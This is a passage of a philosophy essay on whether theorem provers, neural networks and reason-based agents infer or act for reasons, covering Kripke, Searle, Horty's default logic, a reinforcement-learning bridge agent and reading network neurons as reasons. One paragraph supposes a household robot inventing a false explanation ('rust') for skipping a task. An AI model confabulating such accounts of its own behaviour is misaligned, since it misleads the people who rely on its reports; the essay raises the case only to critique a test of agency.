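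Perhaps taking consists in following a rule such as modus ponens. That would explain why people who can reason about wet streets can use the same pattern to reason about kinds of space-time they barely understand. Boghossian considers someone whose policy is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. To follow the policy, and not just happen to conform to it, she must grasp what it requires, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she should answer it now. But drawing that conclusion is an inference. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule requires an inference, nobody can make a first inference.

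One might reply that an automatic mechanism applies the rule, registering the logical form of the premises and producing the conclusion without the person being aware of it. This is a fair description of a theorem prover. Boghossian allows that some quick, automatic thinking might work this way, but he denies that reasoning does when a person is aware, or could become aware, of why she moves from one belief to another. In 2012 he preferred to treat rule-following as basic, which means giving up on explaining it in other terms.

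By 2018 Boghossian thought he could stop the regress. A tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. This general intention controls her strokes without any inference during the rally, and taking could control a conclusion in the same way. A person also doesn't need an inference to get into the state of taking, since she can have a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In everyday reasoning the state is usually tacit, like a practised user's grasp of how to unlock a phone.

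This is a plausible answer to the regress, but it weakens one reason for excluding machines. If a general intention can guide behaviour without an inference, it does not count against a prover that its code does the same. Boghossian rules machines out for a different reason. He is interested in inferences for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and when a machine goes wrong we blame its designers, builders or users. By this standard he also doubts that animals infer, including birds such as the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal that has proved harmless. Responsibility may be a good guide to which inferences matter when we judge people's rationality, but it is less clear that a transition must meet this standard to be an inference.

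Others would give up the taking condition. Wright (2012), in a reply to Boghossian, agrees that an automatic mechanism cannot satisfy the condition, and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. According to Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, people regularly infer without representing what they are responding to, or why. If these critics are right, something else must distinguish inference from the depressed man's train of thought.

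### Dispositions, mistakes and quus

That difference could be a general disposition. On this view, someone infers by modus ponens if she is reliably disposed to move from any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p then q" to the belief that q. The depressed man's disposition links only two particular thoughts. A working theorem prover has the general disposition, and is more reliable than any person.

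The usual objection is that a disposition determines what someone would do, while a rule determines what she should do. Saul Kripke pressed this point in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

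x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that you remember your past sums perfectly, but he asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why having always been disposed to say 125 may not be enough to show that you meant plus. Some numbers are so long that you would die before taking them in, so you have no disposition to add them. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers would therefore fit all your dispositions. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions settle what she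 means, she is correctly calculating some other function, but we want to say that she is adding and gets it wrong.

Several philosophers have tried to repair the account. Simon Blackburn compares a person who will never do the very long sums to a glass that would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. Boghossian replies that the glass could break there without changing, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to do the sums. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers that people give when they are clear-headed. But this helps only if clear-headed people answer correctly, and whether an answer is correct depends on what they mean. David Lewis proposes that adding is a more natural thing to do than "quadding", so it is a better candidate for what anyone means. This gives a principled way to choose between the two, but it is not obvious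 how one mathematical function can be more natural than another.

If Kripke is right about machines, a prover does not avoid the problem, even though anyone can read the rule in its code. His argument, as the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation* summarise it, is that a machine is finite, so the same problem arises for it, and that it can break. Suppose that a memory fault makes the prover write "not q" instead of "q" whenever a formula has more than a million symbols. Engineers would call this a fault because they intended the machine to apply modus ponens. But the machine's behaviour also fits a rule that agrees with modus ponens up to a million symbols and then departs from it. The engineers' purpose makes modus ponens the rule and the departure from it a malfunction.

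Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference suits provers better than most accounts do. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) explains that it requires two mental states with a sentence-like structure, a built-in rule that applies to them because of that structure, and no outside factor causing the transition between them. A system can have a rule built in even if errors usually keep it from conforming, so the woman who forgets to carry could still have the rule for addition. But to apply the account, we must already know which of her answers are errors. A prover meets every requirement except the one that its lines be mental states, which is in dispute.

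On Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, we can say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Provers have some place in such practices, since Lean's developers would repair its kernel if someone found a faulty rule in it. But the kernel doesn't correct itself or others, or say why an answer is wrong, as a child eventually learns to do after others correct her.

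With a neural network, there isn't even a written rule to consult. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) measures how accurately language models add numbers of different lengths. The models were nearly perfect on lengths within their training range, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. The paper also examines six remedies from earlier work. Many of them helped with longer numbers, but none removed the collapse.

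We might say that these models learned something like quus. Their collapse counts against their having learned to add, since people who know how to add make more slips as sums get longer but do not suddenly fail at a particular length. But even a better result would not have answered the sceptic because, as Barman and colleagues point out, success on any finite set of tests fits many rules that give different answers in other cases. The same is true of a person's answers, so Kripke's argument alone gives us no reason to think that people follow rules and machines don't.

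### The Chinese room

Suppose we grant that a prover follows rules. Its symbols might still mean nothing to it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and instructions in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the instructions and passes others back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in five steps:

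1. Searle could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese by attending only to the shapes of the symbols.
2. He would then have everything that a computer has merely by running that program.
3. He would not understand any Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other program, because a person could follow its formal rules without understanding what the symbols mean. So no program is enough by itself for understanding.

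Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be thinking machines. He thought brains think because of their biological powers, not because they run the right program.

The systems reply rejects the step from 3 to 4. The man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the stock of symbols and the paper he works on. He does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

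This answer is inconclusive, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, although he does not. Similarly, the memorised program might understand Chinese although the man does not. Searle's further response is more persuasive. The only reason to think that the memorised program understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that we can also describe a stomach as processing information, yet nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. This response removes the support for the systems reply without refuting it.

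A theorem prover is an even clearer case than the room. Suppose an engineer replaced "allergic" with "squiggle" and "penicillin" with "squoggle" throughout the hospital's drug table and rules, and in line 1. The prover would go through the same six steps and derive that the rules forbid amoxicillin. Its derivation doesn't depend on any connection between the word "allergic" and allergies.

### Borrowed meaning

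The prover's symbols mean something to the hospital's staff. Philosophers call this meaning borrowed, or derived. A red traffic light means "stop" only because people use it that way. The pharmacist's belief that her patient is allergic seems to have original meaning, because it is about the allergy whether or not anyone else interprets it. Searle held that all the meaning in a computer is borrowed from the people who program and use it, which seems right for the prover alone.

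The hospital assistant also has a network, which connects the prover to patients' notes. Searle considered a similar suggestion, the robot reply, according to which a computer would understand if it had a camera and could move about. He noted that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, unknowingly receiving some of his Chinese symbols from the camera and sending others to the motors. He would understand no more than before. The systems reply is available here too, and it has more support because the robot's symbols have regular causes in the world. The hospital network is less directly connected to the world, because it responds to what a nurse wrote about a rash and not to the rash.

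A central question of Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) is whether such connections can give a machine's states meaning. They imagine a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She wonders what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, but they don't help. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to predict people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever favour an externalist answer, on which the meaning of a state depends partly on its relations to things outside the system. Here those relations include the network's history, since programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given past applicants.

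On a view like this, the hospital network's 0.97 could be about an allergy because pharmacists labelled the training notes, and their labels depended on which patients were allergic. The meaning originally came from the pharmacists, but it need not keep depending on them. A child also learns the word "allergy" from other people and can then use it to think about allergies without them.

Externalists still have to explain what counts as a mistake. Suppose the hospital's network has learned to recognise one clinic's style, and it gives a high score to a patient there who has no allergy. The score could count as wrong about the allergy or right about the style. The pharmacists' labels were for allergies, which supports the first interpretation, but the network's behaviour fits both, just as past sums fit both plus and quus.

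### The prover, the network and the hybrid

The standards give different verdicts on the parts of the assistant and on the whole.

| Standard | Prover alone | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets from input to output without treating its rules as premises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is reliably disposed to draw the right conclusion | Yes, given its premises | Only for notes like those in its training | Only if line 1 is reliable |
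| A built-in rule responds to the structure of its states | Yes, but they may not be mental states | Doubtful | Yes, with the same doubt |
| It takes its premises to support its conclusion | No sign of this | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| Its states have meaning apart from its users | No | Yes, on an externalist view | Yes for line 1, on the same view |

The network has a stronger claim to be inferring under Cameron Buckner's account of inference, which Gottlieb and colleagues also discuss. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kick them to death, but some lions in one reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. When a lioness judges that a stuck giraffe is like earlier ones, Buckner counts this as a simple inference, although she follows no formal rule. A network that scores a new note by its similarity to earlier ones does something comparable.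 The prover does not, because it never judges similarity.

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish inference from association more sharply. In their view, language models only associate, if they think at all, because we can change how they move from one state to another only in the ways we can change an association. The hospital's network fits this description. If it gives too much weight to one clinic's notes, no argument could correct this, and an engineer would have to retrain it. Language models are harder to classify, because they often change an answer when a user points out a false premise, which at least looks like responding to a reason.

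The hybrid has both a state that may be about an allergy and a rule that operates on that state, and neither of its parts has both. If the systems reply is right, the assistant as a whole might therefore infer that the rules forbid amoxicillin, even though the prover works the same way whatever line 1 means. On Boghossian's view, the assistant would still not be inferring, because nothing in it takes lines 4 and 5 to support line 6.

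A different hybrid, AlphaProof, might come closer to inferring. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, argues that simple robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether one proposition follows from another and let the answer guide what they believe. AlphaProof has the structure Pettit asks for, since its search depends on Lean's check of each step. But it would be taking one line to support another only if the result of that check meant, for the system itself, that the step follows. An engineer could swap the words "valid" and "invalid" throughout the program and AlphaProof would find the same proofs, which suggests that the result has no such meaning for it.

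## Machines that choose by explicit reasons

The rule in the hospital assistant's proof forbids every drug in a class to which a patient is allergic, without exception. Pharmacists and doctors weigh an allergy against other reasons. If only a penicillin could treat a patient's life-threatening infection, a doctor might give it despite the allergy, while still treating the allergy as a reason against it. The six-line proof cannot represent a reason that is outweighed. If engineers simply added the premise that the rules do not forbid a drug when nothing else will work, the prover could derive both that the rules forbid amoxicillin and that they do not, and from that contradiction it could derive any statement.

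Some researchers have designed agents around rules that other rules can override. These agents are promising candidates for acting for reasons, because their reasons are listed in the program, where anyone can read them.

### Default rules

These agents use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in the version given in Horty (2012). A default rule links a fact, which is the reason, to an action or conclusion that the fact favours. The rule's conclusion stands unless something defeats it, unlike a conclusion that follows by modus ponens, which stands whatever else is true.

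*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) describes a case in which you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. You ought to rescue Max, although your promise is still a reason to go to lunch. Nair and Horty argue that the natural explanation, that one reason outweighs the other, is incomplete. You need to weigh the reasons only if you cannot do both things, and working out whether you can may take further reasoning.

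A reason can also stop counting even though nothing outweighs it. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and then Rachael tells you that Eric cannot tell birds from other things. Rachael's report removes your reason to think that Tweety is a bird without giving you a reason to think that he isn't. Philosophers call this undercutting, as opposed to rebutting, in which a stronger reason supports the opposite conclusion. In the hospital example, discovering that no other drug will work rebuts the case for withholding amoxicillin, while discovering that the allergy note belongs to another patient undercuts it.

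### A conflict worked through

Suppose the hospital assistant has two default rules:

- The allergy rule: if the patient is allergic to penicillins, withhold amoxicillin.
- The last-resort rule: if no other drug will treat the infection, give amoxicillin.

The patient is allergic, no other drug will work, and the assistant cannot both give and withhold the drug. The designers have ranked the last-resort rule higher.

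Horty's method is to consider each set of rules that a reasoner might accept and keep only the stable ones. Relative to a set S, a rule is binding if it passes three tests:

1. It is triggered: the background facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, entail the rule's premise.
2. It is not conflicted: those facts and conclusions do not entail the opposite of the rule's own conclusion.
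3. It is not defeated: no triggered rule of higher rank has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules this one out.

Horty calls S a proper scenario if the rules binding relative to S are exactly the rules in S. Someone who accepts such a set has no grounds for adding or dropping a rule. Two rules give four sets to check, and the facts trigger both rules in all four.

| Rules accepted | Allergy rule | Last-resort rule | Binding rules | Proper scenario? |
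|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defeated | Passes | Last-resort | No |
| Allergy only | Defeated | Conflicted | None | No |
| Last-resort only | Conflicted and defeated | Passes | Last-resort | Yes |
| Both | Conflicted and defeated | Conflicted | None | No |

The assistant cannot accept both rules, because their conclusions together contradict the fact that it cannot do both, and a contradiction entails the negation of every statement. Only the last-resort rule by itself forms a proper scenario, so the assistant ought to give the amoxicillin. The allergy rule stays on the list and will determine what the assistant ought to do the next time another drug would work.

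If the designers had not ranked the allergy rule and the last-resort rule, neither could defeat the other. Each rule alone would then be a proper scenario, and the logic would not determine which to follow. Horty's earlier paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) also covers cases in which the ranking is itself a conclusion of default reasoning. In such cases, a fact about the patient, such as a very mild past reaction, could change which rule ranks higher.

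### An agent at a bridge

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) combine this logic with reinforcement learning. Their agent is rewarded for delivering packages quickly on a small grid, where a narrow bridge crosses the water between two shores. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

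The reward covers only deliveries, so something else has to make the agent take account of people. The simulation labels each situation with the morally relevant facts: B if a person is on the bridge, and D if a person is drowning. The agent also has a reason theory, which consists of default rules and a ranking. In the example, the theory contains a waiting rule, "if B, wait", and a rescue rule, "if D, rescue". At each step the program does the following:

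1. It reads the labels, which trigger some of the rules.
2. It works out which of those rules the agent cannot obey together, and adds this to the background facts.
3. It finds the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
4. It blocks every move that does not fit the rules in that scenario.
5. The learned policy, which is what training on deliveries has produced, picks one of the remaining moves.

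The moral dilemma arises when the agent is at the northern end of the bridge, one person is standing on the bridge in front of it and another is drowning beyond. To rescue the drowning person, the agent has to move down. To wait, it may move left, right or up, stay idle, or try to pull someone out from where it is. No move appears on both lists, so the program records that the agent cannot do both. The background facts are then

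W = {B, D, ¬(wait ∧ rescue)}

This conflict has the same form as the one over amoxicillin, except that the agent has not yet learned a ranking. There are two proper scenarios. Suppose the agent happens to pick the one with the waiting rule. The filter then blocks the move down, and the agent does something else while the person drowns.

A "moral judge", who may be a human or another program, then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The program adds the rescue rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rule the agent acted on. Next time, only the rescue rule forms a proper scenario, and the filter leaves only the move down. The agent begins with no rules, so it can acquire its whole theory through such corrections. Baum and colleagues leave the treatment of inconsistent corrections to later research.

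### What the implementation found

The 2024 paper presented a design without testing it. Dargasz (2025) built and ran a version for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent can avoid pushing people while it makes its deliveries, so a filter is enough for that duty. The filter relies on a second network's estimates of which moves would push someone off the bridge. Rescuing someone is a separate task, so when the rescue rule is binding, the program hands control to a third network trained only to rescue people. The judge in the tests was a program with both rules and their ranking already written into it.

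Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each and then gave the agent 100 episodes of feedback, after which its reason theory matched the judge's. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent delivered every package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them every time. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, and its duties conflicted in 44 episodes, so it seems to have pushed people only when the higher-ranked duty required it.

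For comparison, Dargasz trained an ordinary network on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. In its own 1,000 episodes, this network also delivered every package, made all 874 necessary rescues and pushed nobody. In the dilemma, it waited one step for the bridge to clear, because the drowning person could last that long. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there for them.

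Judged only by results, the rival is the better agent. Dargasz objects that the rival had learned the timing of one particular simulation, which would not apply to a real river. The worry is reasonable, but the thesis could not test it by training a rival on varying drowning times, because the method for setting the rival's reward works only when each move has a fixed result.

Dargasz tested the reason-based agent in an uncertain world, starting each run from the dilemma. When a person in the water had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of knocking someone in, 1,000 runs produced 761 successful rescues and 456 pushes. Raising the chance of drowning to 30 per cent resulted in 413 rescues and 450 pushes. The agent always headed straight for the drowning person because neither of its rules includes probabilities.

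The agent can also have the same rules as the judge but interpret them differently. The judge expected it to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever had fallen in first. But the networks had learned from their rewards that the agent could step onto an occupied bridge as long as it didn't push anyone, and that it should rescue the nearest person first. The judge kept correcting the agent by citing rules it already had, so the corrections had no effect.

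### Conforming to a reason and acting on it

Does this agent act for the right reasons? The case is strongest when it abandons a delivery to rescue someone. The fact that a person is drowning triggers a rule, and the rule switches control to the rescue network. Without the rule, the agent would have carried on with its delivery. This meets Davidson's demand that a reason cause the action, provided that the label D amounts to something like a belief. (Whether a system must be conscious to have reasons at all is a separate dispute.)

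The case is weaker when the agent waits. The filter blocks the move down and leaves five others, and the agent moves left because training has given that move the highest estimated reward. The person's presence on the bridge explains why the agent didn't move down but not why it moved left. A pharmacist also needs a further reason to choose azithromycin once an allergy has ruled out amoxicillin, but she can usually say what it is, whereas the agent has only a number for each move. The number is an explanatory reason for the move left, but nothing in the reason theory favours that move over the other four.

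Sometimes the filter does not have to intervene at all. Another of Dargasz's simulations has two bridges, and a person stands permanently on the left one, which is on the shortest route. An agent trained without the filter learned to go left. When Dargasz switched the filter on, the agent kept trying to step onto the left bridge and delivered none of 1,000 packages. An agent trained with the filter on learned to cross by the right bridge, and it delivered all 1,000 packages without pushing anyone.

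Once this second agent has learned its route, the filter has nothing to block. The agent conforms to the reason not to push the person, because it does what that reason favours, but it does not follow that the agent acts on that reason. The filter would have stopped it from going left, but that does not explain why it keeps to its route, just as a locked door does not explain why someone stays in a room she never tries to leave.

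One could reply that the filter shaped the route earlier, during training. People have habits like this too. A child whose parents have often stopped her from running into the road may later keep to the pavement without thinking about cars. Whether she does so because cars are dangerous depends partly on whether she would, for example, get out of the way if a car mounted the pavement.

Dargasz similarly moved the person to the right bridge without retraining the agent. The agent still took the right bridge, and it pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 runs. It had no competing duty to excuse this. The network that estimates danger had been trained to detect it only on the left bridge. After Dargasz retrained that network, the agent pushed nobody, but it delivered only 586 packages because it was still trying to use the right bridge. It also needed a new delivery network before it would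 cross by the left bridge. Its original route suited the person being on the left bridge, but it was not a response to where the person was.

The designers claim less than the phrase "acting for the right reasons" suggests. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it overall. But someone can have a good reason to do something and do it for a different one, like the woman who turned on the television because she was lonely. Dargasz grants that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense.

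In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues from the same group extend the design to other kinds of AI agent, including language models. They take an "as-if approach" to moral agency, which does not commit them to the view that such systems are moral agents. In their example, a patient tells a therapy assistant that they are going to hurt themselves and asks it not to intervene. One rule favours reporting the danger, another favours following the patient's wishes, and neither outranks the other. The bridge agent would have picked at random, but this design lets the language model choose, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is. In such cases, the explicit reasons only narrow the options, and a learned process makes the decision. The group has not yet evaluated the full system.

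### A second explanation

These doubts all concern what caused the agent's movements. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, proposes a test that does not require reasons to be causes, in an argument that Hooker has also developed with Tae Wan Kim. It goes roughly as follows:

1. All behaviour has a causal explanation, whether in terms of biology or of circuits and algorithms.
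2. Reasoning has causes too, so we cannot pick out actions as the behaviour that reasoning determines and nature does not.
3. What distinguishes an action is that it also has a second kind of explanation, as the outcome of deliberation in which the agent adduced reasons for it.
4. A machine's behaviour could have both explanations, even if an engineer could predict all of it from the program.

A hiccup has only a causal explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups also has an explanation in terms of reasons. The person may have heard that it works and thought it worth a try. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent and reasonable to attribute to the agent.

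Hooker imagines a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and water would make them worse. When the owner asks how it knows, it says that its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and told it to keep away from water. Hooker thinks it is rational to regard the robot as an agent if its owner can routinely have such conversations with it.

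The bridge agent passes a small part of this test. Dargasz's program can display which facts hold and which duties are binding, so we can answer "Why did you abandon the delivery?" by saying that someone was drowning. The program provides no answer to "Why did you move left?", and it cannot continue the conversation as the robot does. Hooker would not require a reason for every movement, since people act from habit much of the time. But Hooker defends habits because we choose when to begin a habitual activity, as a driver chooses to get behind the wheel, and the bridge agent never chose its route that way.

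A more serious difficulty is that the reasons an agent gives may have had nothing to do with what it did. Hooker suggests training a network to "concoct reasons" for whatever it produces, which engineers could then check against ethical principles. Suppose the robot skipped the dishes because of a scheduling fault and made up the story about rust when its owner asked. The conversation could be the same. Hooker could reply that once we knew about the fault, it would no longer be reasonable to attribute the reason to the robot. But we would be rejecting the reason because it did not help produce the behaviour, so this reply makes causation part of the test again. The bridge agent does better here than a robot that explains itself in conversation might, because the rule it displays is the one that switched control to the rescue network.

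Hooker also argues that a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Someone who lies for convenience cannot consistently suppose that everyone with the same reason lies, because then nobody would believe the lies. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons are incoherent and that the lie is not an action. This is hard to accept, since the corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company plainly acts for a reason. But one can accept the test of two explanations without this claim.

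### Whose reasons are they?

Even if explicit rules produce the agent's actions, the reasons might belong to the people who wrote the rules. Dargasz's agent learned its rules from feedback, but the feedback came from a program that already contained them, so the agent ended up with a copy of the rules a programmer had chosen.

The ranking is the best evidence for this objection. Dargasz can explain that the duty to rescue should come first because the judge does not know how long the drowning person will last, or whether a collision would knock anyone in. The agent has the ranking but not this justification. It therefore could not reconsider the ranking, as a person who accepted the justification could, if it found out the odds and learned that most rescues were failing. Nothing in its theory connects the ranking to what anyone knows about the odds.

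Hooker answers that a machine can act on reasons that its designers chose in advance, since "nature and society do the same to us". The pharmacist learned about penicillin allergies from teachers, perhaps at first as a list to memorise. If taught reasons belonged to the teacher, she would have hardly any of her own. A rule also differs from the fact that triggers it. The hospital assistant's designers decided that allergies in general should count against giving a drug, but they had never heard of this patient, so they could not have withheld the amoxicillin because this patient is allergic.

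This seems enough to answer the objection that a reason cannot be the agent's own if it came from someone else. The assistant still falls short of the pharmacist, who can ask what the allergy rule is for and notice when it does not serve that purpose. She might find that the rash in the old notes was probably measles, and question whether the rule applies before anyone corrects her. The bridge agent changes its theory only when the judge tells it to, and it cannot ask whether the judge is right. Jahn and colleagues suggest that their design could in principle let an agent challenge its reason theory, although the human or committee advising it would keep the final say. An agent that could object to a rule by pointing out what the rule was for would have a much better claim to be acting on reasons of its own.

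## Whether neurons can be treated as reasons

The bridge agent has a list of rules, but a learned network chooses among the moves the rules allow, and the network has only a number for each move. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose that the numbers inside a network can be reasons too. They treat each neuron (a unit of the network) as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others, and give a formula for how strongly it does so.

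The reasons here are epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something. Black clouds, for example, are a reason to believe that it will rain. Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* develops the theory behind the formula. In this theory, reasons are facts that affect belief somewhat as forces affect a body. Each has a strength, and reasons can oppose one another and add up.

### From activations to strengths

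The theory starts with a finite set of possible worlds. For a neural network, each world is a situation in which someone could use it. Suppose an engineer tests one neuron of the hospital's network on four patients' notes, some of them from the clinic with the distinctive style of writing:

| World | Is the patient allergic? | Is the note from the clinic? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
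| 2 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | −1 |
| 4 | No | No | −1 |

A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The patient is allergic" is the set containing worlds 1 and 2, and "the note is from the clinic" is the set containing worlds 1 and 3.

A reason is a vector, here a list with one number for each world. Each number measures how strongly the reason supports that world being the actual one. Hornischer and Leitgeb fill this list with the neuron's activations, so the neuron in the table is the reason (2, 1, −1, −1).

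A reason should change what a rational person believes. Let b(w) be the probability she gives to world w beforehand, and let x(w) be the neuron's activation in w. After she takes the reason x into account, her probability for a proposition A is

b∗x(A) = [sum of e^x(w) · b(w) over the worlds in A] / [sum of e^x(w) · b(w) over all worlds]

In other words, she multiplies the probability of each world by e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the activation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which x supports A depends on how much this changes the odds of A:

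strength = ½ log { [b∗x(A) / b∗x(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] }

The formula uses the natural logarithm, which makes the strength positive if the odds go up and negative if they go down. The ½ sets the scale so that a vector with 1 in every world where A is true and −1 in every other world supports A with a strength of 1. The formula applies only if A was neither certain nor ruled out beforehand.

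If the four notes are equally likely, the calculation for "the patient is allergic" goes as follows:

1. The odds of an allergy start at 1, because two of the four worlds contain one.
2. The multipliers for the four worlds are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72, and e⁻¹ = 0.37 twice.
3. The worlds with an allergy add up to 10.11, and the others to 0.74.
4. The new odds are 10.11 / 0.74, or about 13.7, which is a probability of 0.93.
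5. The strength is ½ log 13.7, or about 1.31.

The same neuron also supports the proposition that the note is from the clinic, but only with strength 0.46. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and the method can describe such a neuron without picking one of them as its meaning.

To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors. Suppose a second neuron has the vector (−1, 1, 0, 0), which by itself supports an allergy with a strength of 0.22. Adding this to the first neuron's vector gives (1, 2, −1, −1), which supports an allergy with a strength of 1.31, no more than the first neuron did alone. The second neuron makes world 2 more likely and world 1 less likely, and these effects cancel out once the first neuron has made world 1 the most likely. So strengths add up for single worlds but not always for broader propositions.

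Updating on one neuron and then on the other always gives the same result as updating once on their sum. Hornischer and Leitgeb also describe the combined result as a weighted average of the separate updates, but this cannot be right in general. If the second neuron had been an exact copy of the first, each update alone would have given an allergy a probability of 0.93, so any weighted average would also be 0.93, but the combined update would have given 0.996.

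### Reading digits

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on LeNet, a small network of a classic design, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits. It was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They sampled 1,024 labelled images not used in training to serve as their worlds, and treated them all as equally likely. The proposition "the image shows a 3" was the set of these images labelled 3.

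Most neurons in the early layers had strengths near zero, and neurons in later layers had larger strengths. One neuron supported the proposition that the image shows a 3 with a strength of 2.36, enough to multiply the odds by about 112. In the output layer, the neuron for each digit strongly supported that digit, and the other neurons counted against it.

These strengths show which neurons vary with the digit, but not whether the network uses them. To find out, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed some activations and looked at the network's answers. They worked on a layer of 128 neurons just before the output, in two ways:

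- To turn the network away from a digit, they took images of that digit and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against it. If a neuron's mean activation was m and its current activation was a, they set it to m − 3a. A neuron with a mean of 1 and a current activation of −2, for example, would go to 7. The network then gave a different answer every time, for every digit except 1.
- To turn the network towards a digit, they took images of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target, this time to m − 5a. The network answered with the target digit about 60 per cent of the time, for every target except 3, 4 and 9.

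The second result is more impressive because damage could easily stop a network from answering "7" but would rarely make it answer "4" whenever the experimenters chose 4. A network answering at random would give the chosen answer about one time in ten.

### Training for better reasons

The strengths can also be part of training. Hornischer and Leitgeb made two copies of an untrained digit network and gave them the same images in the same order. They trained one copy in the usual way. For the other, they added a penalty that shrank as each output neuron came to support its own digit more strongly. Both reached an accuracy of about 99.1 per cent. In the second copy, the harder intervention now worked between 60 and 80 per cent of the time for every digit.

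They then attacked both networks with adversarial noise, which is calculated to cause mistakes. The extra training was not aimed at such attacks, but under a moderate attack the copy that had received it was right 78.6 per cent of the time, against 69.9 per cent for the other. Under a stronger attack, the figures were 44.6 and 27.1 per cent.

Better reasons may not by themselves make a network harder to fool. Hornischer and Leitgeb also tried a second penalty, which compared each output neuron's vector with an ideal reason for its digit. It improved the interventions much more than the first, to well above 90 per cent for every digit except 2, but it did not protect the network against noise. The first penalty rewards output neurons for separating right answers from wrong ones more widely, and perhaps that separation made the network sturdier, rather than better reasons in any fuller sense.

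### Changing a review from positive to negative

The last experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The worlds were 1,024 prompts, each asking for the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. The "neurons" were the 896 positions in a running list of numbers that each of the model's 24 layers updates, rather than units of the usual kind. Hornischer and Leitgeb worked out how strongly each position supported the proposition that the sentence was among the 25 most positive, and did the same for the 25 most negative.

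They then gave the model 500 new sentences and a differently worded question, with the answers "a) positive" and "b) negative". It got 91.2 per cent right. When it correctly answered "positive", they set the five positions that most supported positivity to m − 5a, and the five that counted most against it to their means. This changed 97.9 per cent of those answers. The corresponding change for correct "negative" answers, with m − 7a, changed 98.6 per cent. A general disturbance that pushed the model towards one answer could explain either result, but not both. Still, each sentence had only one other possible answer, so this is an easier test than turning a 7 into a 4.

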